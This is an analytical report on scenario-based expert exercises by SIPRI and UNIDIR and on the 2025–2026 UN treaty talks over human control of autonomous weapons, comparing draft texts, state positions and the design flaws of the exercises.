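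Leaving out the answers also helps governments that have not yet taken a position on autonomous weapons. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, many states still have no position or lack the staff to take part in the UN talks. Officials in such a country could work through the convoy scenario with their own military lawyers before adopting another government's view.

UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) says the main international benefit of the scenarios is that states can compare how they interpret and apply the law without disclosing sensitive information. A government could say that it would require an operator to confirm each truck in Land-102, and explain why, without revealing its munition's range or its rules of engagement.

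But secrecy also makes the comparison less informative. Suppose one government accepts an operator on the loop for the convoy and another insists on approval for each strike. They may interpret the law differently, or the first may have better software. Nobody else can tell which unless both reveal how accurate their weapons are, which is the kind of detail they want to keep secret. The compendium asks users to label anything they add, and in international sessions to make clear whether they are giving a national position, a hypothetical analysis or tentative thoughts. These labels help, but they don't show how much a government's answer depended on its equipment. Governments could avoid the problem by agreeing on an invented weapon for the session, as SIPRI did with Alpha-100. They could then compare their interpretations of the law, although they would learn less about how their own weapons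 would perform.

The compendium also does not record what experts think, although those who helped to write and test its 43 scenarios must have formed opinions about some of them. By contrast, UNIDIR's exercises of 2020 and 2021 and SIPRI's of 2024 produced at least rough accounts of where participants agreed. The compendium's user guide ends with a step for recording findings but contains no request to publish or pool them. If several governments published answers to the same version of Land-102, negotiators could directly compare official positions on one attack, which no earlier exercise has allowed them to do.

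The compendium does not include answers to its scenarios, so a group cannot use it to check whether its own answer is wrong. For example, a group might decide that every truck on the road is a target because some trucks carry munitions. The facilitator could ask for the group's reasoning and record it, but is not supposed to advocate another interpretation. Someone in the group would have to know the law and be willing to object, and a small government team may not include such a person.

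The choice of questions can also favour one side, even if nobody intends it. One question meant for all the scenarios is whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one with the same intended effect. This test makes sense if the law requires a result, but someone who thinks it requires a human judgement might object to the question itself. Persi Paoli and colleagues state that including possible uses of autonomous weapons does not mean endorsing them, though critics of scenario exercises worry that rehearsing such uses makes them seem normal.

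UNIDIR first announced the compendium under a different name, in *Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026). A field manual usually contains instructions for soldiers, so the present title better suits a book without answers. On 3 July 2026, UNIDIR announced plans to promote the compendium over the following months through online briefings, training programmes and workshops in individual countries, and to produce a digital version with more options for customising the scenarios. Governments could then fit Land-102 to their own forces more easily, but their answers would be harder to compare unless the software recorded every setting that users changed.

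## The treaty talks: turning answers about cases into a general rule

A group that works through the convoy scenario ends with an answer about one convoy, but a treaty has to cover weapons and places that nobody has described yet. Negotiators who want to use that answer must decide which facts led to it and base a rule on those facts.

Most of SIPRI's participants tolerated a munition that could search 20 square kilometres for tanks for up to two hours, in an area without civilians. A drafter could turn that judgement into a rule about the target, the place or the size of the search. All three rules would permit the original attack, but they could differ on other attacks.

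| New attack | Only objects that are military by nature | Only where there are no civilians | At most two hours and 20 square kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tank in a village, ten-minute search | Permitted | Prohibited | Permitted |
| An armed pick-up truck in an empty desert, one-hour search | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted |
| A warship on an empty sea, ten-hour search | Permitted | Permitted | Prohibited |

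The attack that participants tolerated met all three conditions, so the exercise cannot show which of them a general rule should require. Requiring all three would permit little beyond the original case, while requiring at least one would permit a ten-minute hunt for people in a crowded market, since that stays within the limits on time and area.

### Three ways to write the rule

The simplest rule would set one minimum level of control for every autonomous weapon, such as requiring a person to approve each strike. Officers would know what to do, and investigators would know what to look for. But such a rule would outlaw the guns that protect ships from missiles. Singapore made this point to the GGE in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript. Singapore's delegate said that incoming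 threats arrive within seconds, leaving a person no time to intervene meaningfully.

Drafters could lower the minimum enough to allow the ship's gun, perhaps by requiring only that a person switches the weapon on. But that rule would also permit a munition that searches for targets over a town all afternoon. A single minimum is either too strict for missile defence or too weak for almost everything else, so it needs additional rules.

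A second solution sets different levels of human control for different types of use. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who work with Sharkey's five levels, wanted to define "meaningful human control" more precisely and identify what a new CCW protocol would have to contain. Such a rule might accept a human veto as sufficient for guns that shoot down missiles, require human approval for strikes on tanks in open country, and require a person to choose the target wherever civilians live.

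This is closest to how experts answer in scenario exercises, since they ask for more control as the danger to civilians grows. But the classes are hard to define. A pick-up truck with a gun on the back is used like a tank but was built as a civilian vehicle. A fast munition can leave open country and reach a village within a minute. The rule also needs a default for uses that nobody listed. States developing new weapons would probably refuse to sign a rule with a strict default, while a lenient default would allow any use the drafters failed to foresee.

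The third solution is a general formula that each user applies to the case at hand. IHL already works this way when it forbids "excessive" harm or asks for "feasible" precautions. One formula can cover both a submarine and a ship's gun, but two armies can apply it honestly and reach very different limits. One might let a munition search 20 square kilometres for two hours, while the other allows only one square kilometre for five minutes. Both could call their control appropriate, even though the first search is 480 times as large when area is multiplied by time.

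Governments in the GGE combined a few prohibitions with a general formula and a list of measures meant to make the formula specific. Much of the dispute in 2026 was about what the formula meant and whether the list was compulsory.

### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgement"

The group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus and without prejudging its nature. A single objection could therefore remove a sentence. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a draft of 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control. By December 2025 the formula had become a general requirement with recommended measures. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international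 law, in particular IHL. States "should" ensure it through measures that include these five:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations with due regard for ethical considerations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning
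- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to "military objects"

The first three and the last require substantial work from planners. The fourth is weaker than it looks because "and/or" lets a timer replace an operator who can switch the weapon off, so a munition that nobody can communicate with after launch could satisfy the whole list.

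Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also moved the formula from the part on existing IHL to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons. He explained that the first part was meant for obligations states already have. The move made the formula easier to accept for governments that deny it is existing law, but also easier to treat as optional.

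The United States would not accept the words "human control". *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and that many delegations rejected this as too weak to protect civilians. Under the American wording, a commander who planned an attack carefully and in good faith might comply even if nobody could limit what the weapon did afterwards. In response to the more general complaint that the language was new to IHL, Pakistan argued that the group should ask whether the safeguards meet present challenges, regardless of the wording of older treaties.

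At the September session the chair proposed the phrase "control and human judgement", in which "human" applies only to "judgement". United Nations records show that Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the system while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one kind of control that compliance with IHL may require. On this reading, a geographical limit built into the software counts as control if a person has judged it sufficient.

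Other governments accepted the new order reluctantly. Greece preferred the old one but could accept a text making clear that people exercise the control. Canada wanted the rest of the paragraph to keep people deciding how much control is necessary. The draft described people as exercising control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh worried that this phrase could reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural.

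The ICRC took a position between these. It agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but argued that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This fits the first half of the requirement it had written with SIPRI in 2020, which called for reasonable certainty about the effects. It could also allow a weapon that strikes without supervision in a well-chosen place.

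One proposed edit came close to settling the question that divided SIPRI's participants over the trench. Singapore, responding to suggestions from Ireland, objected to a phrase under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". This would have made it hard to rely on a judgement at launch alone. Singapore said the phrase implied constant human control, contradicted the notion of autonomy and could not work in air defence. The objection is strong for air defence but much weaker for a munition that flies for two hours, and a general rule has to cover both with the same wording.

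Delegations also disagreed about whether all the listed measures are mandatory. The ICRC said that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary, and pointed out that they set no maximum area or time. An army could therefore apply every measure and still choose a very large area and a very long time. Canada said that the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations, which would let an army skip a measure that it considers unnecessary.

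### What the governments adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September 2026. The chair had recommended that evening that delegates "stop the clock", and they finished in the early hours of the next day, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

In den Bosch presented the result to governments the following week. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, under the elements, people must exercise control and judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. They must also be able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. People and states remain responsible for what happens. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgement and control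 "directly or indirectly", which is the qualification that matters most for the level of control.

This does not establish a fixed level of human control. A person who sets the area, time and target profile before launch exercises control indirectly, so an army can argue that nobody has to approve each strike or be able to recall the weapon.

The table compares the December draft with the result.

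| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", direct or indirect |
| Legal yardstick | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Gone |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | Gone |
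| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | Gone |
| Changes the system makes to its own mission | Not without a person, if significant | Among the points France called absent or in need of more work |
| Targets | "Military objects" | Restriction already missing from the July draft |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Present in the July draft, then cut |

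Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support. Austria also complained that a few delegations proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute after three years of work.

The organisation also describes the legal scope as narrowed to IHL alone, whereas the chair spoke of international law applicable in armed conflict. Lawyers often use that phrase as a synonym for IHL, but a government could read it more broadly. Bangladesh had argued for a reference covering human rights law and international criminal law, and Israel had argued against one. The chair's wording meant that neither had to concede the point.

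According to a second United Nations transcript, from 3 September, some delegations refused to accept the word "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture because it sounds like a treaty. The chair feared that "should" would make existing obligations look weaker than they are, so he removed the whole paragraph and left the issue for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this. Acheson reports that observers had disliked the paragraph because it would have let states keep unlawful weapons for training.

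The loss of predictability and explainability from the text is relevant to the disagreement among SIPRI's participants over machine learning. The July draft would have given some support to those who wanted to ban its use for recognising targets. Under the adopted elements, they can still argue that people do not understand the effects of such a weapon, but they have to base this on a more general requirement.

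None of this is binding. In a statement that the United Nations published with the chair's explanations, Türkiye said that the word "must" in the text only reflects obligations that each state already has. Panama, by contrast, warned against reading the elements as weakening existing prohibitions of indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

### The munition on the highway

SIPRI's highway case shows how far the adopted elements reach. In it, a munition searches for armed pick-up trucks after the enemy jams its radio link.

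The elements clearly cover this weapon. Shortly before the adoption, the chair recorded an understanding that a weapon remains within the definition if the personnel give it "a category or class of targets" and it selects which objects in that class to attack. An army therefore cannot avoid the definition by arguing that its own planners chose the targets when they wrote the profile of an armed truck. The understanding does not cover a weapon sent against a specific group that the personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation.

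He also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. So an army apparently cannot take the munition outside the elements by putting an operator on the radio link. That would settle whether a weapon that an operator can veto still counts as autonomous, which was unclear in SIPRI's discussion.

| Question about the munition | Under the adopted elements |
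|---|---|
| Does the definition cover it? | Yes |
| Is it prohibited because trucks are not military by nature? | No |
| Can the army blame the software for a wrong strike? | No, people and states stay responsible |
| Must a person judge whether the attack complies with the law? | Yes |
| Must that person see the truck before the strike? | Left to the user |
| How recently must someone have checked the highway for civilians? | Left to the user |
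| How long may the munition search, and how large an area? | Left to the user |
| How often may the software mistake a civilian truck for an armed one? | Left to the user |
| Must the munition break off when the link fails? | Left to the user |

The elements do include restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL. These restrictions would rule out the attack if the user could not limit its effects as the law requires, but the user makes that assessment first.

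The existing duty to verify targets may already answer one of the open questions. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that nobody can complete this verification at activation if the system selects the target. At launch, the commander can make the legal judgement that a truck carrying a turret is a military objective, but a person or machine can only establish later that the object on the road is such a truck. The article cites the American military's law of war manual, which requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target, and the Karadžić judgment, where the test was what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object.

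A supporter of the munition could answer that the software provides the confirmation, within limits the commander judged sufficient. The phrase "directly or indirectly" is compatible with that answer, but also with the view that an operator must confirm every truck. Two parties to a treaty with this wording could disagree in good faith about whether the same strike was lawful.

### What each side wants

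The ICRC thinks the elements are enough to start negotiations but not enough for a treaty. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which builds on its December 2025 position paper, proposed two additions to the July draft. One would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, which would ban the munition on the highway. The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this restriction, although the December version had only the vaguer term "military objects".

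The other addition would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. A munition that recognises tanks would still be permitted, even if the tanks have crews inside, because its target profile describes a vehicle. Negotiators can apply this rule without first agreeing on what human dignity requires. Both proposals are rules of the second type, which set limits by class of target. The ICRC wants them in addition to the general formula.

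Stop Killer Robots still calls for "meaningful human control" and lists an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects as one of its key components. That understanding depends on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, the terms the governments cut. The campaign also wants every provision that prevents harm to become a legal requirement. Before the November conference, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

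The United States praised the adopted elements, especially the definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. It wants the group to work out in more detail how existing IHL applies, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and a voluntary exchange of national practice. Its own standard is still the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Sari (2026) cites in the version of 25 January 2023 as current. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is another general formula.

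At home, though, the American formula comes with more rules than the one in Geneva. In the annotated edition by Scharre (2023), the directive applies to design, development, acquisition and testing as well as use, and extends to guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The Pentagon thus already regulates two stages, design and development, that the adopted elements no longer mention. This does not make a treaty unnecessary, though an American official could argue that it does. A government can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, and the American one does not bind Russia.

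The wording of such rules can also determine what AI companies' contracts allow, as a dispute earlier in 2026 shows. Varella reports that the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and that the government then designated it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI reached an agreement instead. Its contract reportedly excludes the independent direction of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore restricts an attack only if one of these already requires human control.

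Russia told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully and that it sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control an important means of ensuring compliance but said, according to the United Nations transcript, that "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states". Russia can therefore endorse a general formula without changing anything, because in its view each state decides what the formula means. Türkiye went further and said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

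Austria objects to this freedom. It warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that would undermine the law, and argued that another round of discussion would not resolve anything. South Africa and Panama also called for negotiations, and Panama proposed limiting the group to five meeting days a year if it merely continued as before. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combines binding and political commitments. France said it could support a mandate to negotiate, and would settle for one that everyone agreed on. India preferred further deliberation and asked that any future framework not restrict legitimate research.

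The number of states that wanted negotiations had grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. By the following March, Varella counted more than 70. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them in August, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 in September. That is a majority of the 128 parties, but the CCW cannot make decisions by majority.

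### The November mandate

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference start negotiations. According to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), governments instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

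The word "elaborate" in the mandate was a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports the conference's Swiss president as saying that some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". It also names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement, which most countries supported. A government that negotiates is usually understood to be working towards an agreement it may sign, while one that helps to elaborate an instrument can say that it is still discussing what the instrument should be.

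According to Anews, the expert group will develop the instrument over two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing to a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee the month before, in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

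The new mandate is a step forward because it calls for an instrument, while the previous one called only for elements of one. But the states that kept "negotiate" out of the mandate can also keep "binding" out of the recommendation in 2028 if the group still decides by consensus. Supporters of a treaty could look for another route. Panama had already suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which covers conferences on amendments and new protocols. Others want to move the talks to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. South Africa and South Korea warned against moving them, because the main military powers might then stay away, and a strict treaty that none of them joined would not govern most autonomous weapons.

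### Did the exercises influence the text?

There are signs that scenarios reached the negotiators, but no direct evidence that an exercise changed the wording of the elements. SIPRI (2020) and the Red Cross hoped for influence and expected the practical elements of human control to be "at the heart of any policy response by states". The December 2025 draft resembles their findings, with limits on targets, time and area, a defined perimeter, and a way to deactivate the weapon.

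The resemblance has at least two possible explanations. The ICRC helped to run the 2019 Stockholm workshop and then argued for these measures in the talks, so it may have brought the ideas with it. But the ICRC also told delegates that the measures reflect how armed forces already use weapons, including autonomous ones, so negotiators who knew nothing of the workshop could have taken them from military manuals.

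Governments also brought their own scenarios. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States gave the group several uses of autonomous functions and asked when a commander may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. Six years later, Singapore similarly used its air-defence example to argue against a particular phrase. Both governments already had a position and chose examples to suit it.

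UNIDIR's scenario exercises came closest to the drafting. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops based on the scenario compendium, held from 8:30 to 10 a.m. on the first four days of the final session. A delegate could have discussed whether a person must check a truck before a strike, then negotiated the paragraph on human judgement later that day. But by then the group had been working on its text for more than two years. When the chair later listed what had shaped the result, he named working papers, textual proposals and informal consultations, and did not mention a scenario exercise.

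The text also gives little evidence of strong influence. In SIPRI's exercise, nearly everyone opposed software that keeps learning after activation, and more than half wanted to ban attacks on objects that are not military by nature. The December draft had a provision on each point. By September the restriction on targets was gone, and France considered the limits on self-modification unresolved. A view held by most participants influenced SIPRI's report, but one government's objection could block that view in the GGE.

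## How the design of an exercise shapes its answers

Suppose a lawyer thinks a munition may attack soldiers only if an operator can cancel the strike. In UNIDIR's exercises of 2020 and 2021, she would have chosen a human on the loop. In SIPRI's 2024 exercise, the munition had to work without a radio link, so she would have had to declare it off limits. UNIDIR would have recorded her as accepting some autonomy and SIPRI as wanting a ban, though her view had not changed.

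Delegates who cite these exercises need to know how much design choices like that one affect the results. The table compares the four main exercises with a smaller study by Verdiesen and Dignum (2022), *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*. They asked experts to rank an autonomous weapon's possible responses to a threat, discuss the values at stake, and then rank the responses again.

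| Exercise | Participants | What varied | What stayed fixed | Form of the answer | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI and the Red Cross, 2019 | 29 speakers and participants | Surroundings, target profile, features of the weapon | No published list | Open discussion, from which the authors derived three kinds of control | No |
| UNIDIR, 2020–2021 | 198 technical, military and legal experts | Type of target, whether its location was known, risk to civilians and infrastructure | A land war between two states, with no details of the enemy's capabilities | One of four levels of control at each of five steps | Yes, to start discussion; no published tallies |
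| Verdiesen and Dignum, 2022 | 12 experts with usable answers | What the weapon does about a threat | One scene, in which soldiers clear bombs from a road | A ranking of six options, before and after discussion | Yes |
| SIPRI, 2024 | 22 named experts, mostly IHL lawyers | Target, surroundings, software | Weapons meant for use without a radio link, by a state under attack | A verdict with reasons, then a checklist of controls | Only in words such as "most" |
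| UNIDIR compendium, 2026 | Whoever uses it | Several facts per scenario, in three versions each | A basic case, from which users label every change | Users' own legal analysis | No |

### Which disagreements are real

When two exercises reach different results, their design may explain the difference, because the organisers changed the people, the weapon and the form of the answer together. Boulanin and colleagues expected weapons used against people to always need supervision or approval, while half of SIPRI's group in 2024 would have let Beta-100 clear a trench without either. The earlier conclusion was the authors' own, in a project that the Red Cross helped to run, and the later one came from participants' answers about a single trench, so the difference does not show that experts had become more permissive.

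Disagreement within one exercise is better evidence, since everyone judged the same weapon on the same form. Some of it may still come from missing facts. SIPRI gave no test result for Beta-100's ability to recognise raised hands, so two participants who agreed about the law could have reached opposite verdicts if one assumed it worked 99% of the time and the other assumed 60%. But the participants also argued over whether anyone has to check for surrender at the moment of the strike. No test result would settle that, so at least part of the split over the trench is probably real.

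Bruun adds in a footnote that the outcome participants wanted, for political, ethical or operational reasons, probably determined how they analysed the case. If she is right, the disagreement is real but comes partly from those preferences, so better legal arguments would not remove it.

A finding is most reliable when exercises with different designs all produce it. Experts in the 2019 workshop and both later exercises wanted more control when civilians were in greater danger, although the organisers had asked them in three different ways. But the exercises are not fully independent. Martijn Hädicke and Netta Goussac both took part in SIPRI's exercise and advised UNIDIR on the compendium, and Ilse Verdiesen was also in SIPRI's group. The Dutch and Swiss governments helped fund the work behind all four exercises.

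### What a menu does to the answers

Persi Paoli and colleagues report that few of UNIDIR's participants chose either full direct control or a human off the loop across the steps of an attack. Random answers would have produced much the same result, so it does not by itself show that experts support a middle course. With four levels to choose from at each of five steps, the chance of randomly choosing "off the loop" at every step is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, and the same is true of full direct control. If all 198 experts had filled in all four scenarios at random, their 792 answer sheets would on average have included fewer than one of each kind.

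Chance would also produce this result, so it is weak evidence that the experts favoured the middle, even though they were not answering at random. The wording may have affected the answers too, because UNIDIR described the ends of the scale as no autonomy and full autonomy, and people who are unsure often avoid extremes. Three of the four options also kept a person involved in some way.

The menu was the same in every scenario, so it cannot easily explain why participants' answers changed. When they asked for more control over the riskier attacks, they were responding to something in the scenarios.

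SIPRI's checklist had a different weakness. It named eleven control measures, such as a time limit and an exclusion zone, and participants answered yes or no to each. They didn't have to give up one measure to choose another, so a cautious lawyer had little reason to leave out any that might help. If SIPRI had asked participants to keep only three, their answers would have shown which measures they considered essential.

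### What the organisers fixed or left out

SIPRI's exercise included the enemy jamming the radio link, which was a good way to find out who thinks supervision is legally required and who thinks it is only desirable. The checklist included supervision and the ability to intervene, but neither would have been possible once the link was jammed. Participants who wanted supervision therefore had to either reject the weapon or accept something else in its place.

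UNIDIR's legal experts, by contrast, had assumed that some communication with the weapon would always be possible. The two groups may therefore share the same view of the law, even though UNIDIR's experts were willing to accept a veto and members of SIPRI's group called for a ban. Organisers could test this by presenting each attack twice, once with a working link to the weapon and once without.

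UNIDIR told its participants nothing about the enemy's capabilities, which some of them considered a key factor. The control an attack needs depends on whether the enemy can jam the link, use decoys or fire fast missiles, so participants had to imagine an enemy. An officer who has fought under constant jamming and one who has served on peacekeeping missions might imagine different enemies and therefore choose different levels of control for the same scenario. The difference in their scores would then look like a disagreement about control.

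In SIPRI's scenario, the enemy, State B, had long-range missiles and could jam signals. In every mission, the weapon belonged to State A, which was defending itself against State B's invasion. IHL places the same duties on both sides, but participants may have been more lenient towards State A because it had been invaded. SIPRI could have tested this by giving the same munition to State B.

### Who takes part

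Bruun names three limitations of scenario exercises: states cannot all prepare equally well, the group may lack some of the expertise the scenarios require, and discussing limits on autonomous weapons may make the weapons seem normal.

Preparing for an exercise takes staff and time, so the discussion can favour governments with more of both. A well-prepared official might bring a detailed example in which a ban would lead to civilian deaths, and a less prepared official may need a week to find the flaw in it. Language can also be a barrier, which UNIDIR reduced in 2020 and 2021 by also running its exercise in French. UNIDIR's compendium of scenarios saves governments from having to invent their own, but it is almost 300 pages long, and a small ministry may not have anyone with time to read it.

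The large share of IHL lawyers in SIPRI's group helps to explain why ethics received little attention. According to Bruun, participants who looked beyond IHL were more likely to want categorical limits, so a different mix of professions could have changed how many wanted a ban as well as the reasons they gave.

The mix of experts in a group can change its result even if no expert changes their mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all IHL lawyers would ban Beta-100, as would four out of five ethicists and human rights specialists. A group of 15 IHL lawyers and 5 ethicists or human rights specialists would contain 11.5 supporters of a ban on average, or just over half. With 5 IHL lawyers and 15 of the others, the average would be 14.5, or nearly three-quarters.

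Organisers also influence the result by choosing whom to invite. In the RAND commentary *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), Yuna Huh Wong, who worked on wargames at the American research organisation, warns that people who develop a military concept and then sponsor a game about it rarely invite its opponents. These sponsors may also be under pressure to call the game a success. SIPRI and UNIDIR were not trying to promote a weapon, and SIPRI invited the Red Cross and civil society. But people who object to the whole exercise may decline to attend, and the results would then understate support for a ban.

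### Whether discussion makes the weapons seem normal

People who believe that weapons such as Beta-100 should not exist may spend much of an exercise discussing how far and how long the munition should fly. Bruun accepts that such a discussion can look like permission, and that someone could use scenarios to normalise autonomous weapons in ways most participants did not want.

The organisers' framing of their questions gives this objection some support. In its second phase, SIPRI asked all participants which restrictions would make use of the weapon permissible, including those who had just said it should not be used. The checklist had no option for people who thought no restriction would be enough. Similarly, the compendium's instructions require users to select an option for using an autonomous weapon before they begin the legal analysis. A government could later claim that experts had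 identified the conditions for using Beta-100, although half of them had rejected it.

Persi Paoli and colleagues reply in the compendium that they include possible uses because the analysis requires them, without endorsing any. Their scenarios also do not assume that an autonomous weapon is necessary, feasible or lawful. Supporters of a ban need scenarios too, because they have to define what they want to prohibit. SIPRI's discussion produced some clear rejections, which a manufacturer could hardly cite as approval. For example, all participants opposed the munition that attacks civilians for their "offensive posture".

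This is a good answer to the charge that the organisers favour the weapons, but it does not address the possible effect on participants and readers, which neither SIPRI nor UNIDIR measured. The objection is a better reason to change the questions than to abandon the exercises, because a boycott would leave the discussion of limits to people more comfortable with the weapons. Organisers could offer "do not use this weapon" as an answer at every stage and report how many people chose it.

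### Does discussion change experts' judgement?

Verdiesen and Dignum came closest to measuring such an effect. They invited 33 experts, of whom 14 took part in two online sessions. Two of the 14 filled in a questionnaire at the wrong time, leaving 12 usable sets of answers. The participants worked in the Dutch defence ministry, research, policy, industry and a non-governmental organisation, and about a third had experienced war or been in a conflict zone.

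In the scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing improvised bombs from a road. It detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres from them. Participants wrote an advantage and a disadvantage of each option for responding and ranked the options. In the online session, they chose the values that mattered for each option, discussed them, and ranked the options again. Verdiesen and Dignum combined the individual rankings with a Borda count, which turns each person's ranking into points and adds them up. In their version, the option with the lowest total was the most acceptable.

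| Option | What the weapon does | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B | Recognises the weapons and asks for permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| E | Also identifies three members of an opposing group by their faces, with 99% confidence, and asks for permission | 3 | 3 |
| C | Recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
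| D | Also identifies the three people by their faces, with 99% confidence, and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| F | None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Only options C and D changed places. Some participants said they had deliberately changed their order, but most said they had not, or had not meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum suggest that the discussion may have influenced people without their noticing, and conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options.

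The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If the totals for C and D were one point apart, a single participant who swapped them would have reversed the group's order. People who consider two options about equally bad may also rank them differently on another day, even without discussion. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that ranked the options twice without discussing them in between.

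The order in which the options were listed may also have affected the results. The questionnaire in the paper's appendix lists them as A, B, E, D, C, F, the same order as the group's second ranking. If participants saw that list, anyone who made little effort to rearrange it would have pushed the result towards that order. Researchers usually avoid this by shuffling the list for each participant.

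Verdiesen and Dignum argue that 12 people are enough because the question was narrow and the participants knew the subject well. That argument is reasonable for a study that collects participants' reasons, but not for one that measures a change. The reasons are the more useful result. For example, an expert in computer vision thought that 99% confidence was too uncertain, while military participants without that expertise thought it made the system more reliable.

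The study also shows how a list of options can limit people's answers. Participants chose from 16 values that included proportionality but not distinction or precautions. They counted proportionality among the relevant values, but mentioned the other two legal duties only when the researchers asked what was missing.

The results on normalisation are mildly reassuring, because the options in which the weapon attacked automatically stayed ranked below those in which it warned the soldiers or asked for permission. But a ranking shows only relative positions, so it would not reveal whether every option had become more acceptable. Option F could not show this either, because it started in last place and could not fall any lower.

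Verdiesen and Dignum found that participants in their sessions learned more about each other's perspectives, but they do not expect the method to produce mutual understanding between supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They suggest holding such sessions before the UN talks so that people other than diplomats can contribute.

### What wargaming experts say about small groups

None of these exercises was a wargame by RAND's criteria, which require at least two opposing sides that can affect the outcome and players who spend much of their time in a role. SIPRI's and UNIDIR's participants mostly commented as experts on an attack that was already planned, which makes these exercises closer to panel discussions. Wong sees nothing wrong with such discussions but regards them as a different tool. Because of this format, nobody had the job of defeating Beta-100. A player in charge of State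 B's soldiers might have ordered them to feign surrender, and the lawyers would then have had to judge a weapon that the enemy was deceiving.

Wong also argues that a game cannot prove a theory, because it leaves out too much of the real world and the same players might produce a different result another time. But it can count against a theory by producing a plausible counterexample. The same applies to claims about human control. If experts agree that a ship's gun may fire at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot, that one case refutes the claim that a person must always approve, whereas a hundred cases in which they wanted approval would not prove it. Organisers can therefore learn more by looking for exceptions to a proposed rule than by collecting examples that fit it.

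Wong also warns that experts may apply familiar thinking to problems it does not suit. A lawyer might treat a munition that searches for two hours like an artillery shell, and the others in the room may not question the comparison if they are all lawyers too. She advises asking at the end of a game what would have to be true for the group's conclusions to be wrong.

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that when organisers run a game only once, with no control case, observers cannot be sure that the issue under study caused the outcome. It adds that a series of games helps little if the organisers keep changing the design. UNIDIR partly avoided this problem by using the same four scenarios in its six regional exercises, but it did not publish a comparison of the regions' answers.

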